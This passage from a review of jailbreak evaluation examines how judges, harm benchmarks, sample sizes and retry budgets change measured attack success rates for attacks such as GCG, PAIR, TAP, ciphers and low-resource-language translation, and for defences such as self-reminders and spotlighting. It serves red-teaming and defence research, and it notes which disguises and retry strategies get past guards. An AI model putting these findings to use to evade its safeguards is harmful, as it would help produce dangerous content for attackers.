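3. The model compares the original request with the reconstructed one and one decoy at a time. It picks whichever asks for the same thing, or neither.
4. The answer counts as a jailbreak if the reconstruction wins most of the five comparisons.

Suppose someone asks how to mine cryptocurrency secretly on hacked devices, and the model explains how to investigate a hacked wallet. The request reconstructed from this answer would be about investigating a theft, so the answer should count as a failure. An ordinary judge model had counted it as a success because the subject was similar. With the new method, the range of results for I-GCG shrank from 82 percentage points to 12, but the method misses some real jailbreaks when a harmful answer is too incomplete to show what the request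 was.

### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the judge changes a ranking of attacks. In October 2026 they ran eight attacks on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 AdvBench requests. They scored the results in three ways, using a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and Qwen3-30B, a larger model from Alibaba that followed StrongREJECT's guide.

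The table shows attack success rates on Vicuna. The second column gives the number of answers per request used to determine the final result. PAIR and the rewriting attack, in which the target model itself rephrases the request, drew more answers than this during their searches, up to 9 and 25 respectively.

| Attack | Answers considered | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's guide |
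|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 4 | 100% | 80% | 6% |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 100% | 4% | 64% |
| Rewriting | 5 | 98% | 34% | 64% |
| PAIR | 3 | 96% | 44% | 34% |
| PAP | 5 | 92% | 18% | 100% |
| GCG | 1 | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| DeepInception | 1 | 78% | 0% | 32% |
| In-context attack | 1 | 40% | 4% | 44% |
| Plain request | 1 | 30% | 4% | 24% |

Rewriting, PAIR, PAP and GCG are nearly tied when success is judged by refusal phrases, with four requests between the first and the last. The classifier ranks PAIR first and PAP last of the four, whereas Qwen3 ranks PAP first, with a success on every request, and rewriting second. PAIR and GCG tie at 34% under Qwen3.

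Part of the change comes from how each procedure handled several answers to the same request. The phrase list counted an attack as successful if at least one answer contained no listed phrase. Qwen3 scored every answer, and the highest score was used. The classifier judged only one answer, chosen by a separate scoring model that may have missed a more harmful one. This could have lowered the classifier's result for PAP, which had five answers per request.

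Four of the attacks had only one answer per request, so the choice of answer cannot explain why their order changes from judge to judge. AutoDAN scores higher than GCG with the phrase list (100% to 90%) and with Qwen3 (64% to 34%), but lower with the classifier (4% to 36%). Differences between the judges must therefore account for much of the disagreement.

The largest gap is for translation into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, languages with relatively little training text. Over the three models, this attack ranked first by the phrase list, with a 96.0% success rate, and last by Qwen3, with 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 answers from Vicuna that the scoring model had selected. In 31 of them, Vicuna had translated the request back into English. These answers count as successes by the phrase list because they contain no refusal, even though they don't help with the request.

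In Luo and Han's test, translation attacks on Vicuna succeeded on almost 99% of requests with one try in each of nine languages, as judged by HarmBench's classifier, so the result above doesn't show that these attacks always fail on the model. They used a different set of languages, some of which Vicuna may read much better. The two judges could also score poor translations differently.

On plain requests, the phrase list and Qwen3 gave similar counts, 15 and 12 successes out of 50. A phrase list may therefore be acceptable for measuring how often a model refuses ordinary harmful requests, but it becomes misleading when an attack changes the form of the answer, as most attacks do.

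None of the three procedures was checked against human labels on these answers, so it is not certain which ranking is best. The best evidence for Qwen3's scores comes from a separate experiment with repeated plain requests. An informal reading there found successes on about 42% of requests, compared with 50% for Qwen3 and 100% for the phrase list. Qwen3 also wrote PAP's prompts and guided PAIR's search, so it was not an independent judge of those two attacks.

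### How a punctuation mark changed a ranking of models

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found a similar problem when comparing models. In November 2026 they sent 250 prompts, one try each, to seven open models. The prompts were plain requests, role-plays, hypothetical scenarios, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests disguised in, for example, ciphers or other languages.

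The first judge counted an answer as a success if it had at least 50 characters and contained no refusal phrase. The second was Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, which labelled each answer as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused.

| Model | Refusal phrases | Phi-4, harmful or partly harmful | Phi-4, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
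| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-8B scored 18.4% and 17.2% by Phi-4's labels, a difference well within what chance could produce. Judging success by refusal phrases made Llama-3.1-8B look the most vulnerable of the seven models and more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3-8B, which could easily have been misread as evidence that Meta had weakened its safety training between the two versions.

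Much of the apparent gap arose because the phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals such as "I can’t help" when the model typed a curly one. The list therefore counted at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals as successes. Correcting these would lower the model's attack success rate from 40.8% to 21.2%, only about four percentage points above Llama-3-8B's. The same error added 31 successes for Llama-3.2-3B. The list also counted as successes many confused attempts to decode a disguised request.

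Phi-4's labels have their own weaknesses. Phi-4 judged only the first 500 characters of each answer and was itself one of the seven models judged. A first check by a non-expert found much less harm than Phi-4 had. After seeing the results, Niloy and Rahaman decided to count partly harmful answers as successes, which raised the overall success rate from 2.6% to 29.1%. Disguises were the most successful type of attack either way, but their rate was 62.3% with partly harmful answers and 7.1% without them.

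Niloy and Rahaman also tested four defences, scoring them only with the faulty phrase list. They used 20 prompts, half disguises and half role-plays, so each answer changes a success rate by five points.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| Keyword blacklist | 35% | 25% |
| Self-reminder | 10% | 5% |
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 5% |
| Perplexity filter | 50% | 45% |

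The self-reminder's lead fits its good results on other Llama models, but these figures add little support. Some of the nine successes on undefended Llama-3.1-8B may have been refusals that the phrase list missed because they had curly apostrophes. A defence would then seem to work even if it only made the model refuse in words that were on the list. Paraphrasing's increase on Mistral is two answers, too few to support a conclusion. The perplexity filter looked for signs such as unusual characters and mixed languages instead of measuring perplexity, so its failure is not evidence about filters that use a language model.

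Phrase lists can also make a useful defence look harmful, as happened to SmoothLLM in Xu, Liu and Liu's test.

### Are the jailbroken answers any use?

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts answers more finely than most judges do, with separate classes for off-topic and incoherent answers that contain no refusal. But a relevant, fluent and detailed answer can still be wrong. A judge model often can't tell whether instructions for something dangerous would work, and neither can most human raters.

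Souly and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks make answers worse by sending 37 kinds of jailbreak prompt to Dolphin, an open model trained to stop refusing. Since Dolphin would answer anyway, a lower StrongREJECT score had to come from a worse answer. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals on three safety-trained models tended to lower Dolphin's scores. They also tended to make GPT-4o less accurate on harmless multiple-choice questions.

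Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured correctness more directly. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless questions about maths or biology, either through an instruction or through fine-tuning, and then used jailbreaks to get the answers back. Because these questions have known answers, no judge had to guess whether the model was right. They define the loss as

jailbreak tax = (A − A′) / A

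where A is the original model's accuracy and A′ is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it did answer. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. PAIR had a tax of up to 91% on these problems, which leaves an accuracy of about 8%. Filling the prompt with many examples of compliance cost the model little accuracy, and so did an instruction that simply cancelled the order to refuse.

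An attack's success rate did not predict its tax, meaning the accuracy the model lost under the attack. On the maths problems, GCG and TAP got past refusals about equally often, but the accuracy of the answers differed greatly. A ranking by success rate can therefore rate an attack that produces mostly wrong answers as highly as one that leaves the model's abilities intact. The size of the loss may differ for harmful requests, because flawed instructions may still be partly useful, whereas one wrong step ruins a maths answer.

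Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was about as high on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as on the 8-billion one. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), however, found a much smaller loss in the strongest Anthropic model tested than in the weakest. The study applied 28 jailbreaks to questions from five biology and science tests. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and reported the best result, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length.

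The choice of attacks may explain the disagreement. PAIR's rewriting can change the problem, and a stronger target model cannot recover information that is no longer in the prompt. Nikolić and colleagues recognised this risk and also tested a version that told the attacker model to leave the question unchanged. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, and 19 of their 28 jailbreaks were ciphers. A cipher preserves the whole question for any model that can decode it, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. GCG, which also leaves the question unchanged, caused almost no loss on any of the models.

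The loss also depends on the task. Across all of Zhu and colleagues' models, jailbroken models lost 12.0% of their normal accuracy on a test that mostly requires recalling biology, but 21.8% on one that requires several steps of reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40%.

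## How far does the ranking depend on which harmful requests are used?

Even with a perfect judge, the success rates would depend on the list of requests. Every attack looks strong if the model answers most of the requests without an attack, and a defence has almost nothing to stop if the model refuses nearly all of them.

### What the lists contain

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, reviewed 37 jailbreak papers and found that most still used AdvBench, the oldest of the five harm benchmarks below. They then built the newest of the five.

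| List | Text requests | Origin | Kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Written by a language model | Includes cybercrime, fraud, terrorism, discrimination and disinformation |
| HarmBench | 400 | Written by researchers, guided by four AI companies' policies | Seven categories, including cybercrime, weapons and drugs, harassment, misinformation and copyright |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 55 new, 18 from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench and a related competition | Ten categories from OpenAI's policies |
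| StrongREJECT | 313 | About 70% new, the rest from older lists | Illegal goods, non-violent crime, hate, disinformation, violence and sexual content |
| GuidedBench | 200 | Selected from 1,823 older requests, most of them then reworded | 15 core topics, plus five such as medical and legal advice |

HarmBench includes 110 requests that come with images. JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, so testers can check for over-refusal. Because the newer lists reuse older requests, similar results on two lists are not fully independent evidence.

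AdvBench contains many near-duplicate requests. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520, so an attack that works well on that subject gains almost five percentage points in its success rate. Mazeika and colleagues found only 58 distinct behaviours in the whole list. Some testers, including Nguyen and colleagues, use a subset of 50 requests chosen to avoid this repetition.

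Other requests are not clearly harmful. In one older list, Souly and colleagues found a question about a drug that is legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answered it. Huang and colleagues rejected questions that are harmful only because of a word such as "illegally", since the same answer would serve a lawful purpose.

Some requests have no answer that a tester could check. Souly and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for a diagnosis but lists no symptoms. Huang and colleagues excluded questions too broad to have a definite answer. Judges may disagree about whether a vague reply to such a question passes.

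Making answers easy to check can conflict with testing for serious harm. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, which makes answers easier to grade and safer to publish. Mazeika and colleagues wanted many of their requests to be hard to answer with a search engine, since a model adds little danger by repeating what is easy to find. In a small test, one team member searched for answers to 20 requests from each of several lists, and found them for half of the AdvBench sample but for none of the sampled HarmBench requests that come with background text.

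### Floors and ceilings

Souly et al. and Huang et al. kept only requests that leading models refused. This suits a test of attacks, because a successful attack has then probably got past a refusal. But it suits a test of defences only if the attacks are strong enough to succeed when no defence is in place.

Bayoumi and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested defences with plain requests. Their undefended models gave harmful answers to only 0.7% of AdvBench requests and 2.2% of JailbreakBench requests. Because of this floor effect, even a perfect defence could lower the JailbreakBench rate by only 2.2 percentage points, about as much as chance alone might. The researchers switched to HarmBench, where undefended Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 34.0% of requests and undefended Llama-3.1-8B to 21.7% (300 requests, one try each, judged by a HarmBench classifier).

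When a defence halves the attack success rate, the drop is much harder to detect if the rate was low to begin with. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 34% to 17% at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula for comparing two independent rates gives about 100 requests with the defence and 100 without it. Detecting a fall from 2.2% to 1.1% takes about 2,100 in each condition, four times as many as AdvBench contains.

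A ceiling effect is the opposite problem. In Luo and Han's test, Vicuna answered so many plain JailbreakBench requests (83% within 15 tries) that the suffix attacks had little room to differ. Ceilings can also hide differences between defences. If an attack succeeds on every request under two defences, the results do not show which defence made the attack more difficult.

JailbreakBench scores were thus near the minimum in one study and near the maximum in another, so the problem comes from the combination of request list, model and number of attempts allowed. A request helps to rank two methods only if one succeeds on it and the other fails. Requests that the model always answers, or never answers, add the same amount to every score.

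### Contextual and copyright requests

Of HarmBench's 400 text requests, 200 are standard ones, which are short and self-contained like AdvBench's. Another 100 are contextual, meaning they come with background text. One, for example, gives details about an invented voter and asks for disinformation tailored to that person. The remaining 100 ask for copyrighted text.

The table shows Mazeika and colleagues' results for Vicuna-7B. The model answered each finished prompt once, although PAIR and TAP also got answers from it during their searches. HarmBench's classifier judged the answers to the standard and contextual requests.

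| Attack | Standard (200) | Contextual (100) | Copyright (100) | All (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 90.0% | 80.0% | 2.0% | 65.5% |
| AutoDAN | 89.5% | 84.0% | 1.0% | 66.0% |
| TAP-T (reused TAP prompts) | 78.4% | 82.8% | 0.0% | 59.8% |
| TAP | 67.3% | 68.7% | 1.0% | 51.0% |
| PAIR | 65.5% | 82.0% | 1.0% | 53.5% |
| Plain request | 21.5% | 52.0% | 2.0% | 24.3% |

GCG leads PAIR by 24.5 points on standard requests but trails it by two points on contextual ones. The pattern was similar on an early 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where GCG led by 79.5% to 58.0% on standard requests and PAIR led by 80.0% to 77.8% on contextual ones. On Vicuna-13B, however, GCG still led by 26 points on contextual requests, so the ranking depends on the model as well as the type of request.

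Vicuna answered 52% of plain contextual requests, more than twice its rate on standard ones, which explains much of the higher success of attacks like PAIR. Mazeika and colleagues do not say why the model refuses these requests less often. The reason may be that they look like ordinary work on a document, while safety training consists mostly of short, direct requests. Judge error is unlikely to explain a gap this large, since HarmBench's classifier agreed with human labels on 94.5% of standard answers and 90.5% of contextual ones.

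Copyright requests have low success rates because the test is stricter. An answer to any other request succeeds if it clearly attempts to comply, even with mistakes, but an answer to a copyright request succeeds only if a program finds that it reproduces the original text. A small model may attempt to comply but fail because it hasn't memorized the text. Success on plain copyright requests rose from 4% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 26% on the 72-billion-parameter one, which suggests that these requests measure memorization more than safety.

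On Vicuna-7B, the copyright requests therefore have almost no effect on how attacks rank. They also limit the overall score, since an attack that succeeded on all the non-copyright requests would reach only about 75%. Bayoumi and colleagues excluded the copyright requests.

The type of request also changes how good a defence looks. Mazeika and colleagues compared R2D2, their adversarially trained model, with Zephyr, a similar model without that training. Plain standard requests succeeded 83% of the time on Zephyr and 1% on R2D2, a relative drop of 99%. Plain contextual requests succeeded 86% of the time on Zephyr and 48% on R2D2, a relative drop of only 44%. R2D2 looks far safer than Vicuna-7B on standard requests (1% compared with 21.5%), but about the same on contextual ones (48% compared with 52%).

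The models that Bayoumi and colleagues tested refused almost everything in AdvBench. HarmBench's standard requests resemble those in AdvBench, so most of the successful attacks on HarmBench probably came from its 100 contextual requests. If so, their comparison of prompt-level guards mainly shows how well the guards handle requests with background text.

### Results by kind of harm

The table shows Chu and colleagues' results for seven of their 16 categories, each with ten questions. GPT-4 judged one answer to each finished prompt. The first two columns of figures are averages over eight models, and each of the last three gives the average success of all attacks on one model.

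| Category | Plain question | All attacks | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate or harassment | 6% | 38% | 63% | 14% | 44% |
| Terrorist content | 8% | 34% | 68% | 16% | 24% |
| Disinformation | 8% | 47% | 71% | 27% | 53% |
| Malicious software | 15% | 44% | 69% | 30% | 38% |
| Adult content | 83% | 61% | 78% | 48% | 83% |
| Political activities | 86% | 67% | 78% | 58% | 89% |
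| Impersonation | 88% | 61% | 71% | 49% | 85% |

In six of the 16 categories, including the last three in the table, the models answered more than three-quarters of the plain questions, and attacks did worse on average than no attack. An attack can spoil an answer that the model would have given anyway. Success rates in these categories are weak evidence of whether an attack can overcome a refusal.

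These six categories can also reverse a ranking of models. Attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4 than on Vicuna in all six, but much less often for hate, terrorism and malicious software. A list with many political questions could therefore make GPT-4 look less safe than Vicuna. The comparison is not exact, because some attacks need the model's weights and could not run on GPT-4.

The category of request matters much less on Vicuna, where average attack success ranged from 62% to 79%, than on Llama 2, where it ranged from 14% to 64%. Because Vicuna had so little safety training, its behaviour differs less between topics, and the choice of request list affects its results less.

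Mazeika and colleagues likewise found that the most vulnerable category depended on the model. Excluding copyright, misinformation had the highest success rate on Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT models, but weapons and drugs had the highest on two other model families. Averaged over all attacks and open models, success rates were similar across categories.

Huang and colleagues' published results show much larger differences between topics, but a calculation error probably inflated them. Averaged over ten attacks, the reported success rate was 29.8% on questions about illegal ways to make money and 4.0% on terrorism. The first topic has 27 questions and the second has six, and across all 15 core topics the rates rise almost in proportion to the number of questions. Each topic's total score was probably divided by 12 instead of by the number of questions in that topic. Correcting for this gives about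 13% for money and 8% for terrorism, with every topic between roughly 8% and 20%.

The error would not affect comparisons of attacks within a topic. Of the six attacks that Huang and colleagues ran on all five of their models, GPTFuzzer came first on 13 of the 15 topics. PAIR led on disinformation, which has only nine questions, and DeepInception led on unfair competition, which has only six. In Chu and colleagues' tests, the attack that Luo and Han call Adaptive was similarly consistent, succeeding more than half the time in every category on seven of the eight models. A different mix of topics would probably not have displaced either attack from the top, although it might have changed the order lower down.

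### How many requests a ranking needs

Suppose the requests are a random sample from a much larger set of similar ones. A 95% interval around a success rate p, measured on n requests, then extends in each direction by about

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

PAIR succeeded on 64% of 50 requests in Zhang and colleagues' grid, and TAP succeeded on 76%. PAIR's 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 50), or 13 percentage points, and TAP's is about 12 points, so the two intervals overlap widely.

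A direct test looks at the difference between the attacks. Its margin combines the uncertainty in both rates, treated here as independent:

margin of difference = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n + p₂(1 − p₂) / n)

| Requests | Margin for PAIR's 64% | Margin for the 12-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.3 points | ±17.8 points |
| 100 | ±9.4 points | ±12.6 points |
| 200 | ±6.7 points | ±8.9 points |
| 300 | ±5.4 points | ±7.3 points |

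With 50 requests, the true difference could range from a six-point lead for PAIR to a 30-point lead for TAP. Quadrupling the number of requests halves this margin of error. With 300 requests and the same success rates, TAP's lead would be between about 5 and 19 points, enough to rank it first.

Both attacks used the same 50 requests, so request-by-request results could settle the question sooner. The published totals, 38 successes for TAP and 32 for PAIR, don't show how many requests both attacks succeeded on. If TAP succeeded on all 32 requests that PAIR did, plus six more, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. If instead TAP alone succeeded on 15 requests and PAIR alone on nine, it would arise by chance about 31% of the time.

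Even 300 requests are too few to reliably detect small differences between guards. On Qwen2.5-7B, Bayoumi and colleagues measured rates of 23.3% with the self-reminder (95% interval 18.9% to 28.4%) and 20.3% with spotlighting (16.2% to 25.2%). If those were the true rates, it would take about 1,450 requests per guard to reduce the margin of error on the difference to 3 points, the size of the difference itself.

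Huang and colleagues defend their list of 200 requests with a resampling test. They drew random samples of between 10 and 200 results, 1,000 times for each size, and recorded how much each attack's score varied. The average interval was 6.2 points wide at 200 results, and it narrowed little once samples exceeded about 100. They consider this precise enough because attacks usually differ by more than ten points. In their results, however, the six attacks that ran on all five models are each less than six points from the next in the ranking.

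Near-duplicates make a list less informative than its size suggests, because an attack that works on one version of a request will often work on the others. If every version of a behaviour gave the same result, AdvBench's 520 requests would provide no more information than 58 separate ones. The margin of error at a 64% success rate would then be at least 12 points, instead of the four that the formula gives for 520.

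Testing more requests of the same kind also cannot show how an attack would perform on another kind. PAIR's interval on Vicuna-7B is about 59% to 72% for HarmBench's standard requests and 74% to 90% for its contextual ones. The intervals do not overlap, though the model, attack and judge are the same.

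## What happens when the attacker can try again or adapt?

A model that chooses its words partly at random may refuse a prompt on the first try and comply on the tenth. An attacker can send the same prompt again, vary it, or revise it after each refusal. All three raise the attack success rate, but how much depends on the attack and the defence.

### How repeated tries add up

Suppose each try at a request has a chance p of success, and no try affects another. All K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

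1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a p = 1% chance of success on each try and K = 90 tries, which is also PAIR's full attempt budget. The chance of at least one success is then about 60%.

The 1% is the success rate per answer (the share of answers that the judge counts as harmful), and the 60% is the success rate per request (the share of requests that draw at least one harmful answer). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison on Llama-2-13B that set one kind of rate against the other. Generation Exploitation drew 392 answers to each request and succeeded on 89% of requests, while GCG, another attack, drew one final answer to each and succeeded on 31%. With a 1% chance of success per answer, 392 tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time, so these figures do not show which attack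 is better.

The formula applies to one request at a time. It gives too high a figure when applied to an average over many requests if some are harder than others. Suppose half the requests succeed on 40% of tries and the other half never do. The average success rate is 20% per try, so the formula predicts success on nearly every request within 49 tries, but the true figure is 50%. If the two halves instead had success rates of 36% and 4%, the average would still be 20%, but about 93% of requests would succeed within 49 tries.

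Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of shift in Llama 2 when they raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable token, and higher values make improbable tokens more likely. Success per answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance, so success per request over 49 tries rose.

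Independence also fails if the tries are not different. A fixed prompt sent at temperature 0 should produce the same answer every time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many distinct answers the tries produced. When an attacker learns from earlier failures, the chance of success can also change from one try to the next.

### Estimating success at a large budget

Testing every request a thousand times takes a lot of compute, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to predict the result from 100 tries. The obvious method, which applies the formula to each request's measured success rate and averages the results, tends to give too low a figure. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per try will show no successes in 100 tries about 61% of the time, and the method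 then treats it as impossible, even though it would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 tries.

Feng and colleagues instead assume that the requests' chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For large budgets this gives

rate at N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n tries) × (n / N)^α

where α describes how many requests have a chance close to zero. A small α means many such requests and a slow rise. If an attack succeeds on 80% of requests within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the estimate for 1,000 tries is about 92%.

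The tests of both methods used three attacks, two target models, two judges and 159 HarmBench requests. The obvious method missed the true success rate at 1,000 tries by 12.0 percentage points on average, and the Beta method by 1.7. One attack, which only changes letters and capitalisation at random, needed 484 tries to succeed on 95% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, as judged by HarmBench's classifier. A tester who stopped at ten or twenty tries would have found a much lower success rate.

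*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that such a simple curve describes how success changes with the number of tries. The estimates worked well up to 1,000 tries but are less certain beyond that.

### Repeating the plain request

Repeated tries can raise the success rate a lot, even without a jailbreak attack. Luo and Han sent 100 plain JailbreakBench requests at temperature 1 and judged the responses with HarmBench's classifier. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

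| Answers per request | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 4% |
| 15 | 83% | 7% |
| 36 | 94% | 9% |
| 80 | 98% | 9% |

With 80 tries on Vicuna, the plain request succeeds more often than any of the four attacks that use a language model to write prompts. On Llama 2 it does far worse than all four, the weakest of which scored 34%. An attack's success on Vicuna may therefore be due more to the number of tries than to the attack itself, but this is much less likely on Llama 2.

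Neither model fits the formula with a single value of p. Vicuna gave a harmful answer in about 32% of single tries. If every request had that chance, about 85% would succeed within five tries, but only 58% did. On Llama 2, 4% of requests succeeded within five tries. If every request had the same chance, 48% would succeed within 80 tries, but the rate levelled off at 9%. A few requests probably account for nearly all of Llama 2's harmful answers, and it refuses the rest very reliably under these conditions.

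Other tests of Llama-2-7B found much higher rates. Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 answers to each of 50 plain AdvBench requests at temperature 0.8. Checking the answers against a list of refusal phrases found at least one success for every request. A trained classifier found one for 80% of requests, and Qwen3-30B using StrongREJECT's criteria found one for 50%. With only one answer per request, all three methods found no successes. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request, but a person's informal reading gave a rate not far below Qwen3's.

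Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of Chu and colleagues' 160 questions at temperature 2.0, and this succeeded at least once for 83% of the questions. When Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks on this model, the best reached 88% and most of the others stayed below 60%, although the two studies did not use identical judges. The choice of questions also makes the 83% look worse than it is. Llama 2 had answered 31% of them on the first try, and Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten questions on political activities.

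It is hard to say which figure best describes Llama 2. A higher temperature cannot explain why Nguyen and colleagues got 50% and Luo and Han got 9%, because Luo and Han used the higher temperature. The requests, the judge and the software that ran the model also differed. Any of these tests would still be a useful baseline for an attack run under the same conditions. If an attack with 50 tries does no better than the plain request with 50 tries, its prompts add nothing.

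### When the budget changes the ranking

When Nguyen and colleagues changed the budgets of two attacks on Vicuna, the attacks' ranking by success rate reversed. The table gives success rates on 50 AdvBench requests, as judged by Qwen3-30B using StrongREJECT's criteria.

| Attack | Original set-up | Success | Changed set-up | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | One answer | 32% | Five answers | 66% |
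| Rewriting | Five searches of up to five rounds | 64% | One search of up to five rounds | 16% |

Rewriting went from leading DeepInception by 32 points to trailing it by 50. DeepInception's gain comes from four extra tries with the same template. Rewriting's loss is harder to interpret because it had both fewer answers and fewer starting points. Each round of rewriting builds on the one before, so a single search that starts badly may never recover. The ranking therefore depends on the set-up, but these results don't show how much of the change comes from the number of answers alone.

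*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 attacks the same limit of 100 answers per request and recorded when each first succeeded. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, with Llama Guard 4 as judge. The random variation attack changes letters and capitalisation. The fixed templates attack stops once it has used every template. In the last column, a failed request counts as 100 answers.

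| Attack | Success | Average answers used |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 2.5 |
| Random variation | 96.0% | 27.4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 96.0% | 17.9 |
| CodeAttack (8 templates) | 95.5% | Up to 8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 92.0% | 22.7 |
| TAP | 91.5% | 16.2 |
| CipherChat (5 templates) | 84.5% | Up to 5 |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 28.5 |
| GPTFuzzer | 78.5% | 30.8 |
| DeepInception (8 templates) | 56.5% | Up to 8 |
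| AutoDAN | 29.5% | 77.6 |

With a limit of five answers, TAP had a success rate of 60.5%, compared with 43.5% for random variation. With 100 answers, random variation did better, at 96.0% compared with 91.5%. A single CodeAttack template succeeded on 62% of requests at the first try, and PAIR needed more than ten tries to catch up. He et al. therefore recommend reporting success at every number of tries up to the limit, not just at the limit.

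The final order does not hold for every model. On GPT-4o, TAP was still well ahead of random variation after 100 answers, at 85.0% to 54.5%. Attacks with equal access to the target can also use different amounts of compute. ReNeLLM needs very few answers from the target, but it may call its own attacker model many times before it sends a prompt.

Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini. Random variation started behind ADV-LLM, which uses a trained model to write suffixes, but overtook it by the 15th try. After 1,000 tries it led by 93% to 75%, as judged by HarmBench's classifier.

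### An attacker with ten attempts against four set-ups

Repeated tries also weaken defences. Bayoumi and colleagues built an attacker modelled on PAIR, which uses Mistral-7B to write the prompts and makes up to ten attempts per request. It gets no information about which defence is in place. The table compares this adaptive attacker with the static test, which sent one fixed prompt for each of 300 HarmBench requests. HarmBench's classifier judged the responses in both tests.

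| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, static | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, static | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence, which combines the prompt-level guards with the model's review of its own answer, had the lowest attack success rate in every column. But on Qwen, allowing ten attempts raised that rate from 9.7% to 45.0%. Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that fixed prompts make the defences on Qwen look about three times as protective as they are. That seems too strong, because the rate with no defence also more than doubled. If protection is measured as the relative reduction in attack success compared with no defence, fixed prompts overstate it for the three defences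 on Qwen by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8. For the layered defence, the reduction shrinks from 72% to 39%.

On Llama, the self-reminder held up better than spotlighting when the attacker had ten attempts, though the static test had left the two too close to rank. The self-reminder let through 49 of the 300 requests, and spotlighting let through 94. Compared with no defence, the self-reminder reduced successful attacks by 66%, close to its 63% in the static test, while spotlighting's reduction fell from 68% to 34%. An operator who chose spotlighting for its slightly better static result would have let through nearly twice as many requests when attackers could retry.

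Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can argue a model out of treating the user's message as data, whereas a plain statement of the model's safety duties gives the attacker less to argue with. They did not test this, and on Qwen the two guards' results were still too close to tell apart. On Llama, the layered defence is not clearly better than the self-reminder alone, since the gap between 11.7% and 16.3% could be due to chance.

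A separate run on 100 of the requests to Qwen tested whether the attacker was learning from the replies or just benefiting from more tries. In this run, the attacker couldn't see the replies and was told only that each attempt had failed.

| Defence on Qwen2.5-7B | Static | Ten attempts, replies hidden | Ten attempts, replies visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 70% | 72% |
| Layered defence | 11% | 41% | 48% |

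The attacker made most of the gain even without seeing the replies. Seeing them added two points with no defence and seven with the layered defence, and both differences could be due to chance. Making refusals less informative would therefore do little against this attacker. A more capable attacker model might benefit more from the same replies. Bayoumi and colleagues did not repeat the control without replies on Llama.

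The attacker's first prompts succeeded about as often as the fixed ones, with success rates within seven percentage points of each other in all eight combinations of model and defence. But the study didn't test repeating the unchanged request ten times, so it doesn't show how much of the later gain depends on writing new prompts.

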